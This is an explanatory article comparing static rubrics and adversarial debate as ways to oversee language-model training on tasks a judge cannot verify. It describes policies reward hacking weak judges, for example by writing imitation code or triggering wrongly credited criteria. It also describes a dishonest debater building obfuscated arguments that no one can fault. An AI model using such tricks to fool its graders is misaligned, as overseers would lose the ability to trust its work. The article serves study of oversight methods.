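# Static Rubrics and Adversarial Debate as Oversight for Tasks the Judge Cannot Verify

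## The problem: grading work the judge could not do

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers improve large language models after their initial training. The model, called the policy, writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. What the policy learns therefore depends on the scores. For some tasks, a program can compute the score by comparing a final number with the known result or by running code against tests. Researchers call these verifiable tasks, and in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes much of the recent progress in reasoning models to them.

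No program can mark a treatment recommendation, a legal memorandum or a research plan in this way. Good answers to such open-ended tasks differ in wording and often in substance, so matching them against a single reference answer rejects too many of them. Someone has to read the answers, but expert readers are slow and expensive, so developers use a second language model, the judge (also called the verifier or the grader). *Judging the Judges* (2026) held the grading criteria fixed, varied the judge, and found that the choice of judge had a meaningful effect on the trained policy.

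A judge need not be able to do the work it grades. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear evaluation criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Most people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they would struggle to define one. The paper's concern is fuzzy tasks that reviewers systematically misjudge. A judge that can neither produce the answer nor check it is in that position. It has to base its verdict on what it can see, such as whether the expected topics appear and whether the terms sound right.

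*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports one measurement in which a judge worked without a reference answer (a correct or expert answer to compare with). The share of wrong answers the judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see. A weak judge is one that is less capable at the task than the policy, and scalable oversight is supervision that stays reliable despite that gap.

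Several methods address this problem. In rubric grading, the judge marks each criterion in a static rubric as met or not met. A static rubric is a weighted list of criteria for the task that someone writes before seeing any answer and that stays fixed afterwards. For example, a rubric for reviewing research proposals in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) penalises uncited factual claims and research questions too broad to measure.

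In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. The hope is that an opponent will direct the judge to the one step that fails. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Some protocols instead use a critic, a model that reads the answer and identifies its flaws for the judge.

Decomposition breaks a long answer into atomic claims, which the judge can check one at a time. Tool use lets the judge run code or consult a source before deciding. A judge that only reads the answer can misjudge even a mechanical requirement, such as a word limit, that the rubric states correctly. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) aims to fix this weakness.

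### The rubric score, and a plan that beats it

Rubrics turn verdicts into a number by weighting them. Desired criteria carry positive weights and undesired ones negative weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

score = (weights of desired criteria met + absolute weights of undesired criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

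The result lies between 0 and 1. A constructed example shows how a judge's lack of expertise affects it. The task is to plan a test of a tutoring programme. The policy outputs a plan to assign pupils to the programme at random, compare their exam scores with those of a control group, and "adjust for hours of study". The programme itself changes how many hours pupils study. Two judges apply the same rubric, but one has no training in statistics.

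| Criterion | Weight | Judge without statistics | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the outcome | 3 | met: 3 | met: 3 |
| Has a control group | 5 | met: 5 | met: 5 |
| Makes a sound adjustment | 4 | met: 4 | not met: 0 |
| States the sample size | 2 | met: 2 | met: 2 |
| Contains a flaw that invalidates the estimate | −6 | avoided: 6 | present: 0 |
| Score | | 20/20 | 10/20 |

The flaw is large. Suppose the programme leads pupils to study 2 more hours, each hour adds 3 points to the exam score, and the tutoring adds 1 point directly. The programme's true effect is then 1 + (2 × 3) = 7 points. A plain comparison of the two groups would show this effect, because chance alone decided who took part. Adjusting for hours means comparing pupils who studied equally long, which removes the 6 points that come from extra study, so the plan's estimate would be 1 point.

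A tutored pupil who studies five hours might have studied only three without the programme, while an untutored pupil who studies five chose to do so unprompted. If motivation also raises exam scores, the adjusted analysis compares less motivated tutored pupils with more motivated untutored ones, so it does not even measure the direct effect.

The first judge's approval is understandable. The plan uses the right vocabulary, and adjusting for differences between groups is often a sign of care in studies without random assignment. But to mark the third criterion correctly, a judge must check whether the programme affects the variable being adjusted for, and the rubric does not tell it to do so.

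*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a different version of the formula, which subtracts the weight of any undesired criterion the answer triggers and divides by the positive weights only. The expert's score for the tutoring plan would then be (3 + 5 + 2 − 6) ÷ 14, or about 0.29 instead of 0.5. The judge without statistics would still give full marks, because no formula can account for an error the judge missed.

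### Three ways an error passes

In the tutoring example, the rubric is adequate but the judge misapplies it. Errors also pass when no criterion covers them or when a criterion is wrong. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction for judges that grade software changes. They separate wrong verdicts from faults in the rubric, which include missing requirements and criteria that do not belong. This distinction matters because a better judge fixes only the wrong verdicts.

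Judges can misapply criteria even when applying them takes no advanced knowledge. Mahmoud and colleagues found judges giving credit when an answer supplied only one of two required things, or when it offered a related idea in place of the required one. The tutoring judge makes the second mistake when it accepts "adjusts for hours of study" as a sound adjustment.

Without its third and fifth criteria, the tutoring rubric requires only an outcome, a control group and a sample size, and both judges give the flawed plan 10 out of 10. The expert can see the problem but has no criterion under which to record it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) show the same problem in medicine. In *When Rubrics Fail*, they deliberately planted errors in answers to medical questions and graded the original and altered versions against the same rubric. In their opening illustration, an answer with a hundredfold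 error in a drug dose gets the same score as the safe one. Across three medical benchmarks, the most common result was a tie.

A rubric writer can try to close such gaps with a catch-all criterion, such as "a flaw that invalidates the estimate" in the tutoring rubric. This nominally covers every fatal mistake, but it leaves the judge to work out whether the answer contains one. An expert can do that, but experts need the rubric least. Farrow and colleagues found that scores under generic criteria varied substantially with the capability of the grading model, and that the differences narrowed as the criteria became more specific.

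A wrong criterion is worse than a missing one because it can reward the error. If "adjusts for hours of study" replaces "makes a sound adjustment", at the same weight of 4, the judge who doesn't know statistics gives the flawed plan 20 and a sound plan, which doesn't make that adjustment, only 16. The expert, applying the rubric as written, gives the flawed plan 14 and the sound plan 16, and only the penalty for a fatal flaw keeps the sound plan ahead.

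Experts sometimes write incorrect criteria, though estimates of how often vary. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a comparison of rubrics for financial research, the expert's rubric contained an error for 3 of 45 questions. One of these rubrics appears to list Tesla's third-quarter car sales as the fourth-quarter figure, so a judge that followed it would mark the correct number wrong. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had independent experts review criteria for legal and financial tasks, and the reviewers and writers agreed on the validity of 93.9% of them.

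Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, report a much worse figure for criteria written by physicians. A majority of five model judges flagged 55.9% of them as misaligned or rigid, meaning that the criterion grades the wrong thing, builds in a false assumption or requires something the question didn't ask for. That figure deserves suspicion because the five judges agreed poorly on which criteria were at fault. In a separate test by Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, a strong model also recognised sound rubrics as sound only 18% of the time.

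Aich and colleagues also found that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the less essential criteria tended to have larger weights, so an answer could fail the most essential criteria and still score well. Simulated experts decided which criteria were essential, so this finding is more a reason to check the weights than a measured error rate.

### Why a false pass does more harm than a false rejection

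A judge can accept a wrong answer or an unmet criterion (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false rejection). Either mistake distorts the score in a one-off evaluation. In training, the policy also responds to the mistake.

Common training algorithms reinforce answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same question. A false rejection withholds that reinforcement from a good answer, but other good answers may still receive it, and the policy can learn to phrase its work in a way the judge accepts. A false pass, however, reinforces a wrong answer.

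How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed random errors, which strike regardless of what the answer contains. In their model the direction of learning depends on one quantity:

J = (share of right answers that pass) − (share of wrong answers that pass)

The policy improves when J is positive, but more slowly as J shrinks. It learns nothing when J is zero and gets worse when J is negative. Rejecting right answers and passing wrong ones lower J equally, so a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has the same J, 0.6, as a judge that passes 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

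Experiments with random errors show at most a modest difference in harm between false passes and false rejections. In the coding runs by Rad and colleagues, with J held at 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false passes and 16.0 when most were false rejections, against 20.8 with a clean signal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), swapped the two error rates and found neither kind of error consistently worse. A judge with 50% false passes and 5% false rejections gave a slightly worse result than one with the rates reversed, but a judge with 50% false passes and 15% false rejections gave a better result than its reverse. They conclude that their results do not establish a general preference for one kind of error over the other, which seems right for random errors.

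The stronger case concerns systematic errors, which depend on some feature of the answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added specific faults to a perfect checker for decimal sums. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a certain formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and ended up about as accurate as with the original checker.

False passes had a different effect. When the checker also accepted near misses, the false-pass rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and stalled below its potential. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the clean checker. The policy had learned to write imitation code and put an arbitrary number where the code's output should be.

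These were toy tasks with planted faults, and none used a rubric. Not every systematic false pass is so destructive. Gupta and Joshi describe a coding experiment in which leaky tests inflated the training score by about 8 points but left accuracy on fresh problems unchanged. They read the literature as showing that an error's frequency matters less than whether the policy can find and reproduce it. False rejections can also do lasting damage if they cover a whole class of correct answers.

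The tutoring judge's error seems dangerous because it recurs whenever a plan adjusts for something the programme changes, and the policy can trigger it with one short phrase in any plan it writes. Raising the score this way, without improving the work or while harming it, is reward hacking. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against a weak judge, wrongly credited criteria made up a growing share of new credits. An expert looking into failures might find a good answer that was wrongly rejected, but is less likely to find a bad answer that passed, because it is among the high scores. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on approval to make this worse over time, since the mistakes that survive it are the ones the reviewer is least likely to catch.

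## The case for rubrics: experts write the judgement down in advance

The judge without statistics misgraded the tutoring plan because the criterion asked for "a sound adjustment" and left the judge to decide what was sound. An advocate of rubrics would blame the wording, since an expert could have written "does not adjust for hours of study, or anything else the programme may change", and made the penalty for a fatal flaw equally specific. Anyone who reads the plan can check it against that criterion, and the judge would then have reached the expert's score of 10 out of 20.

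On this view, a developer pays for expertise once, when someone writes the criteria. A cheaper judge then applies them to as many answers as training requires. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that a judge should be able to assess each criterion without outside context or specialist knowledge. Including the right answer in the criterion can make this possible. The guidelines in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning tasks, reject "Calculates the length of side AB" in favour of "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters".

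### Writing the criteria

The best-known expert rubrics belong to HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, which the physicians had never seen, and had GPT-4.1 mark 41,180 criteria one at a time. For a later benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI had three or more physicians write and adjudicate each rubric.

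*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write criteria at Surge AI, which sells such data. The expert first reads several sample answers and restates what the user wants. For example, someone who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish does not need a beginner's vocabulary list. After drafting a criterion, the expert grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge agrees. The expert then edits the answer to flip the correct verdict and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion asked a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged "his heart". The expert fixed this by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonants. This procedure lets the expert catch some of the judge's mistakes before training starts.

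A strong model can also write the rubric from a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o a question with its reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends about 150 for safety. The rubric includes "about 150 mEq" in an essential criterion, so the judge doesn't need to know what a safe dose is.

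Without a reference answer, the knowledge needed to write the criteria has to come from another source. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches the topic before it writes the criteria. By contrast, the prompt in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) forbids criteria that answer the question, so the judge needs more knowledge of its own. Careless criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. A review of that work, *Rubric-based Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, reports that GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without criteria, but only 42.9% of the time with criteria from a simple prompt. Accuracy was 73.3% after a procedure that split broad criteria and removed misleading or redundant ones.

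### Turning verdicts into a reward

Gunjal and colleagues use the term "explicit aggregation" for a weighted sum of separate verdicts. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. The table applies these weights to four invented answers to the bicarbonate question.

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | A: 150 mEq, fully explained | B: 500 mEq, fully explained | C: 780 mEq at once | D: "150 mEq over four hours" only |
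|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | met | met | – |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | met | – | – | met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | met | met | – | – |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then a lower dose | 0.7 | met | met | – | – |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | met | met | – |
| Says the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | met | met | – | – |
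| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | met | met | – | – |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Difference from the average (0.58) | | +0.42 | +0.23 | −0.26 | −0.39 |

The last row is what matters in training. Gunjal and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the algorithms that reinforce above-average answers. For each of 16 answers to a prompt, it computes:

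advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Answers with a negative advantage become less likely. If every answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Long rubrics make such ties rarer. As Mehta and colleagues point out, an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores higher than one that meets 15, even though both fail the task as a whole. Comparing answers within a group also makes the judge's job easier in one respect, because if a lenient judge credits some criterion to every answer, the scores all rise equally and the advantages don't change.

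In the example, however, training would reinforce answer B, which recommends more than three times the reference dose, and discourage answer D, which has the right dose. The judge made no mistake here. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for a critical one that the answer misses. One remedy is to give credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them.

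Another method is implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The judge can treat a wrong dose as decisive, but only if it understands how much the dose matters, so this method again relies on the judge's expertise.

The choice of weights may matter less than the example suggests. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria and verdicts fixed, varied how they were combined, and found no consistent improvement from more elaborate schemes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% with the full rubrics. With only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9%.

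### What training against rubrics has achieved

For their main experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In relative terms, the models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

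The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is more trustworthy because the correct option is known. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well there too.

A second experiment helps separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the checklist format. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using implicit aggregation for the rubrics.

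| What the judge had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written with no expert input gained 8 points over the bare rating, and that giving the model writing them a reference answer added another 4. In a related test, rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote without references led to a score of 31.9%. Gunjal and colleagues conclude from the 4-point gain that expert guidance is crucial, but most of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge a specific list of things to look for, and a smaller part from expertise recorded in advance.

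Physicians' rubrics also did no better than the model's when the model had a reference answer. But Mehta and colleagues cite a study in which human-written rubrics led to accuracy about 27 percentage points higher than model-written ones with the same judge. The reference answers may explain part of the difference between these findings, because they let the model copy an expert's conclusions.

The results for small judges are encouraging but uneven. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy scored 26.7% when the judge had rubrics and 22.0% when it gave bare ratings. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%. Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether judges preferred a clinician-approved answer to a deliberately worsened version. Rubrics helped judges of every size, and helped the smallest most. But a layperson might notice many of the changes, such as a colder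 tone or a missing disclaimer, and the procedure excluded dangerous advice. The test therefore provides little evidence on whether rubrics help a weak judge catch the hidden errors it is most likely to miss.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) made checklists for 130,000 ordinary user instructions. For each instruction, they generated answers of varying quality, then had a model list the ways an answer could fail and turn them into weighted yes-or-no questions. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored two answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy on each question, and a program also checked mechanical requirements where possible. The policy then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, without the group average that GRPO uses.

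Their most informative comparison keeps the judge the same and removes the checklist:

| Benchmark | Before training | Judge alone | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard (win rate) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 |

Of the methods tested, only the checklist method improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Separately trained reward models, which score an answer directly, gave mixed results, although one did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

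In one example, the judge graded two translations of a greeting into Spanish, one correct and the other a garbled string in several languages. Without the checklist, it gave both 100 out of 100. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The judge could evidently recognise a bad translation, but it didn't use that ability without the list. Since this judge was ten times the policy's size, the study is weak evidence about judges that lack the ability.

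Mehta and colleagues report larger gains with expert-written criteria. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on about 900 tasks, mostly business writing and planning, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The share of criteria the policy met on new tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Its pass rate on MultiChallenge, an independent test of long conversations, rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. These figures come from a single training run, and the tasks require careful attention to many instructions more than specialist knowledge.

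### Auditing and cost

Shan and Shao (2026) argue in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that rubrics also make rewards easier to interpret and control. Separate verdicts show which requirements the judge credited, while an overall rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't explain the missing points. A developer can respond to the verdicts by changing a weight or rewriting a criterion. The verdicts are available even when the judge knows little about the subject. Finding the wrong ones still takes an expert, but the expert can check one disputed criterion without regrading the whole answer. Implicit aggregation, the version that produced the 31% gain, loses this advantage because the judge returns only a rating.

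Separate verdicts also show where judges disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had two models grade reports from three AI research systems against 931 expert-written criteria. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts overall. They disagreed on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about depth or listing items. A developer with a limited budget for experts could have them check critical analysis first. Comparing the judges requires no expertise, but it can't reveal mistakes they both make.

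A static rubric holds every answer to the same standard, whoever applies it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* notes that when answers are graded one at a time, the score also can't depend on the order in which the judge sees them, a known source of bias when judges compare answers side by side. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, adds that concrete criteria make scores more consistent between runs of a judge, though consistent scores can still be wrong.

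Marking criteria separately multiplies the work, which qualifies the cost argument. With 16 answers and an average of 7.5 criteria, as in the datasets of Gunjal and colleagues, each prompt requires 120 verdicts instead of 16 ratings. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score each item 25 times and averaged the results, which took about four days on eight high-end processors. Cutting this to five scores more than halved the time, but the gains were less consistent on one benchmark.

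Even so, the total cost can be small. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging in a training run with roughly 12,800 answers, or about a tenth of a cent per answer.

Judges can be smaller still. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict whether an answer met a criterion. On science questions, the classifier's verdicts agreed with GPT-4o's far more than the model's own written verdicts did (0.835 versus 0.443, out of 1). Used as the judge in training, the classifier raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An ordinary judge with 8 billion parameters raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long. But the classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts rather than scientists', so it also learned GPT-4o's mistakes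 in applying the criteria.

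## The case for debate: an opponent points the judge to the error

An expert can write a criterion against adjusting for study hours only after thinking of that mistake. In a debate, the search for mistakes happens after the answer has been written. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having a second model look for mistakes, so that the judge only has to decide whether the faults it reports are real. A judge who would never have noticed the flaw in the tutoring plan may still recognise it once an opponent explains it.

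The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, telling the truth is the best way to win, so a model trained to win should learn to be honest even if the judge knows much less than the model does.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

In the basic version of debate, two models each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information, and the other loses. Both models may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate.

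Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides after every statement, so the debate ends only when one side can't think of anything else that would change the judge's mind.

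In this exchange, the debaters attack each other's statements instead of listing beaches, temperatures and air fares. A debater who drops its answer for a new one ("Wait, no... Hawaii!") loses. The complete case for Bali would cover every possible objection and every reply to it, while the debate covers only one sequence of objections and replies. If both sides play as well as possible, that sequence is evidence about the rest of the case, because a debater with a stronger objection would have used it.

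Holding debaters to their first answer helps the honest side considerably. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs reveal six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could not see the rest. The honest side won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but 74.4% when the liar could leave it open. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, it identified 59.4% of the digits.

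Another of their examples, counting primes, shows how debate narrows a dispute. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 primes below 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
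| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice's halves must add up to her total, so a false total forces her to give a false half. After four rounds she is committed to the claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that 15 = 3 × 5. The judge does one addition per round and checks one number at the end, without ever counting the primes. For the primes below a million, the same procedure takes 20 rounds. If Alice had told the truth, she could have given a true split in every round, and Bob would have had no winning challenge.

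### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues generalise the example with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. On its own, the judge can answer only questions in the class P. If a model supplies an answer to check, the judge can also settle questions in NP, which may be hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to verify.

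An opponent lets the judge settle harder questions. With one statement from each side, the judge can settle whether Alice has a claim to which Bob has no good reply. With another turn, it can settle whether Alice has a claim that she can defend against any reply from Bob. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on turns. A novice who cannot tell whether an expert's move is good can still count the score after two experts have played the game out.

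The proof makes the strong assumptions that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake in its final check. Irving and colleagues offer the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. In practice, debaters would have to learn to play well through training, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists among its key assumptions that training will not leave certain strategies unexplored. The theorem does establish that a judge's own problem-solving ability need not limit what it can supervise.

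It also leaves open how much of the debate the judge must read, which matters if the judge is an expensive human. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of the debate and its input that a judge has to inspect. In their protocol, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then the result of that step and its two inputs:

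bits inspected ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

For a computation of a million steps, that is about 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 for a million-bit input, whatever the difficulty of the problem, but this is the minimum for problems in which every bit matters. By their formula, a computation that takes the square of the input's length in steps needs up to 43. Both numbers are tiny, but each check in the proof is a single logical operation with a known rule, and a step in a legal argument is much harder to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power, and judges whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, as open problems.

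### Cross-examining the tutoring plan

Debate is well suited to exposing a mistake in the tutoring plan. Suppose the plan's defender argues that adjusting for hours of study makes the comparison fair, since pupils who study more also score higher. The opponent asks the judge to follow one pupil, using the earlier figures of 2 extra hours of study, 3 points per hour and 1 point from the tutoring itself. The opponent also assumes that someone who doesn't study at all scores 50.

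| Pupil | Hours | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Without the programme | 3 | 50 + 9 = 59 |
| The same pupil in the programme | 5 | 50 + 15 + 1 = 66 |
| An untutored pupil who studies five hours anyway | 5 | 50 + 15 = 65 |

The programme raised this pupil's score by 66 − 59 = 7 points, but the plan compares pupils who studied equally long, so it would estimate the gain as 66 − 65 = 1. A judge who doesn't know statistics can check both subtractions. The defender's main reply is to deny that the programme makes pupils study more, but the opponent can point to any homework the programme sets. The exact numbers don't matter, as long as the programme increases study and study raises scores.

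Whoever writes a rubric chooses which points to examine before seeing any answer. In a debate, the opposing model chooses them after reading the answer, and it is rewarded for finding fault. It can therefore raise a mistake that nobody foresaw and explain it in terms this particular judge can check.

One fatal flaw can also decide a debate, whereas the weighted sum for the bicarbonate question let good explanations make up for a dose of 500 mEq. Under Irving and colleagues' rule, a debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's arguments, because otherwise the debate would have to cover them all. They worry that human judges will find the rule unintuitive and keep believing a second, more moving argument that nobody answered. The rule also works better for arguments that depend on every step than for those that add up many pieces of weak evidence. For the latter, they suggest that debaters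 state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author overstated it.

Debate can point the judge to an error, but it lacks a rubric's coverage. A rubric applies the same questions to every answer, while a debate covers only what the opponent raises. If the opponent misses the flaw, the judge is no better able to find it than before the debate.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

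Bob could always pick the false half of Alice's prime count because he could count the primes himself, but an opponent can't always find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, the dishonest side could often build an argument that was certainly wrong somewhere, though neither side knew where. They call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

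Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, and so has no prime factors at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two premises must be false but can't tell which without factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further leaves the honest debater with the same problem.

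Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The dishonest physics arguments looked much more like honest ones. The dishonest debater builds such an argument by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. The claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say. The debater assumes the claim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. It doesn't need to know which of its claims are false, so questioning it won't reveal the weak point.

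Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If the judge has time to check 10 steps chosen at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one. To have a 90% chance, it must check 900. The honest debater can say only that there is an error somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps, where the judge's 10 checks will also find nothing wrong. The judge must therefore either trust long arguments that nobody can fault, and accept false ones, or distrust them and reject true ones.

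Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust essentially only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. This seriously restricts debate's use for expert work. A physician can be justifiably confident in a treatment because of concepts and instincts built up over many cases, yet be unable to explain the reasons in steps a layperson could check. An explanation in such steps might be so long that even the physician couldn't find an error in it.

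The same team found remedies for simpler forms of evasion. A debater may make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suits it. To counter this, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which doesn't know what has been said since. The dishonest side must then settle the details in advance or contradict itself. This doesn't address obfuscation, because the dishonest debater can be clear and consistent about every step.

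### Two replies to obfuscation

One response restricts the arguments that debaters may use. The original theory assumed that the honest side could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real model can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who uses exponentially many. Unlike the original protocols, these also cover systems that behave randomly.

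They assume that the right answer comes from a step-by-step procedure, set in advance, that consults human judgement at certain points and is short enough for the honest debater to run in full. A liar then has to misreport some step of that procedure and can no longer invent a 1,000-step argument. The honest debater has computed every step too, so it knows which step was misreported. But somebody has to write the procedure down, and the physician with good instincts may not be able to.

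The other response changes what the honest side has to prove. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a protocol in which one model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other model, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't have to name the false one. The prover must then pick a probability to challenge and state whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim.

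In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being right and still reject the conclusion, because if the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The prover wins only by showing that some estimate is off in a particular direction. A prover that built its argument without knowing which step is false cannot do this. The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win with computing effort comparable to its opponent's, so refuting a lie that took little computation to produce no longer requires an infeasible amount.

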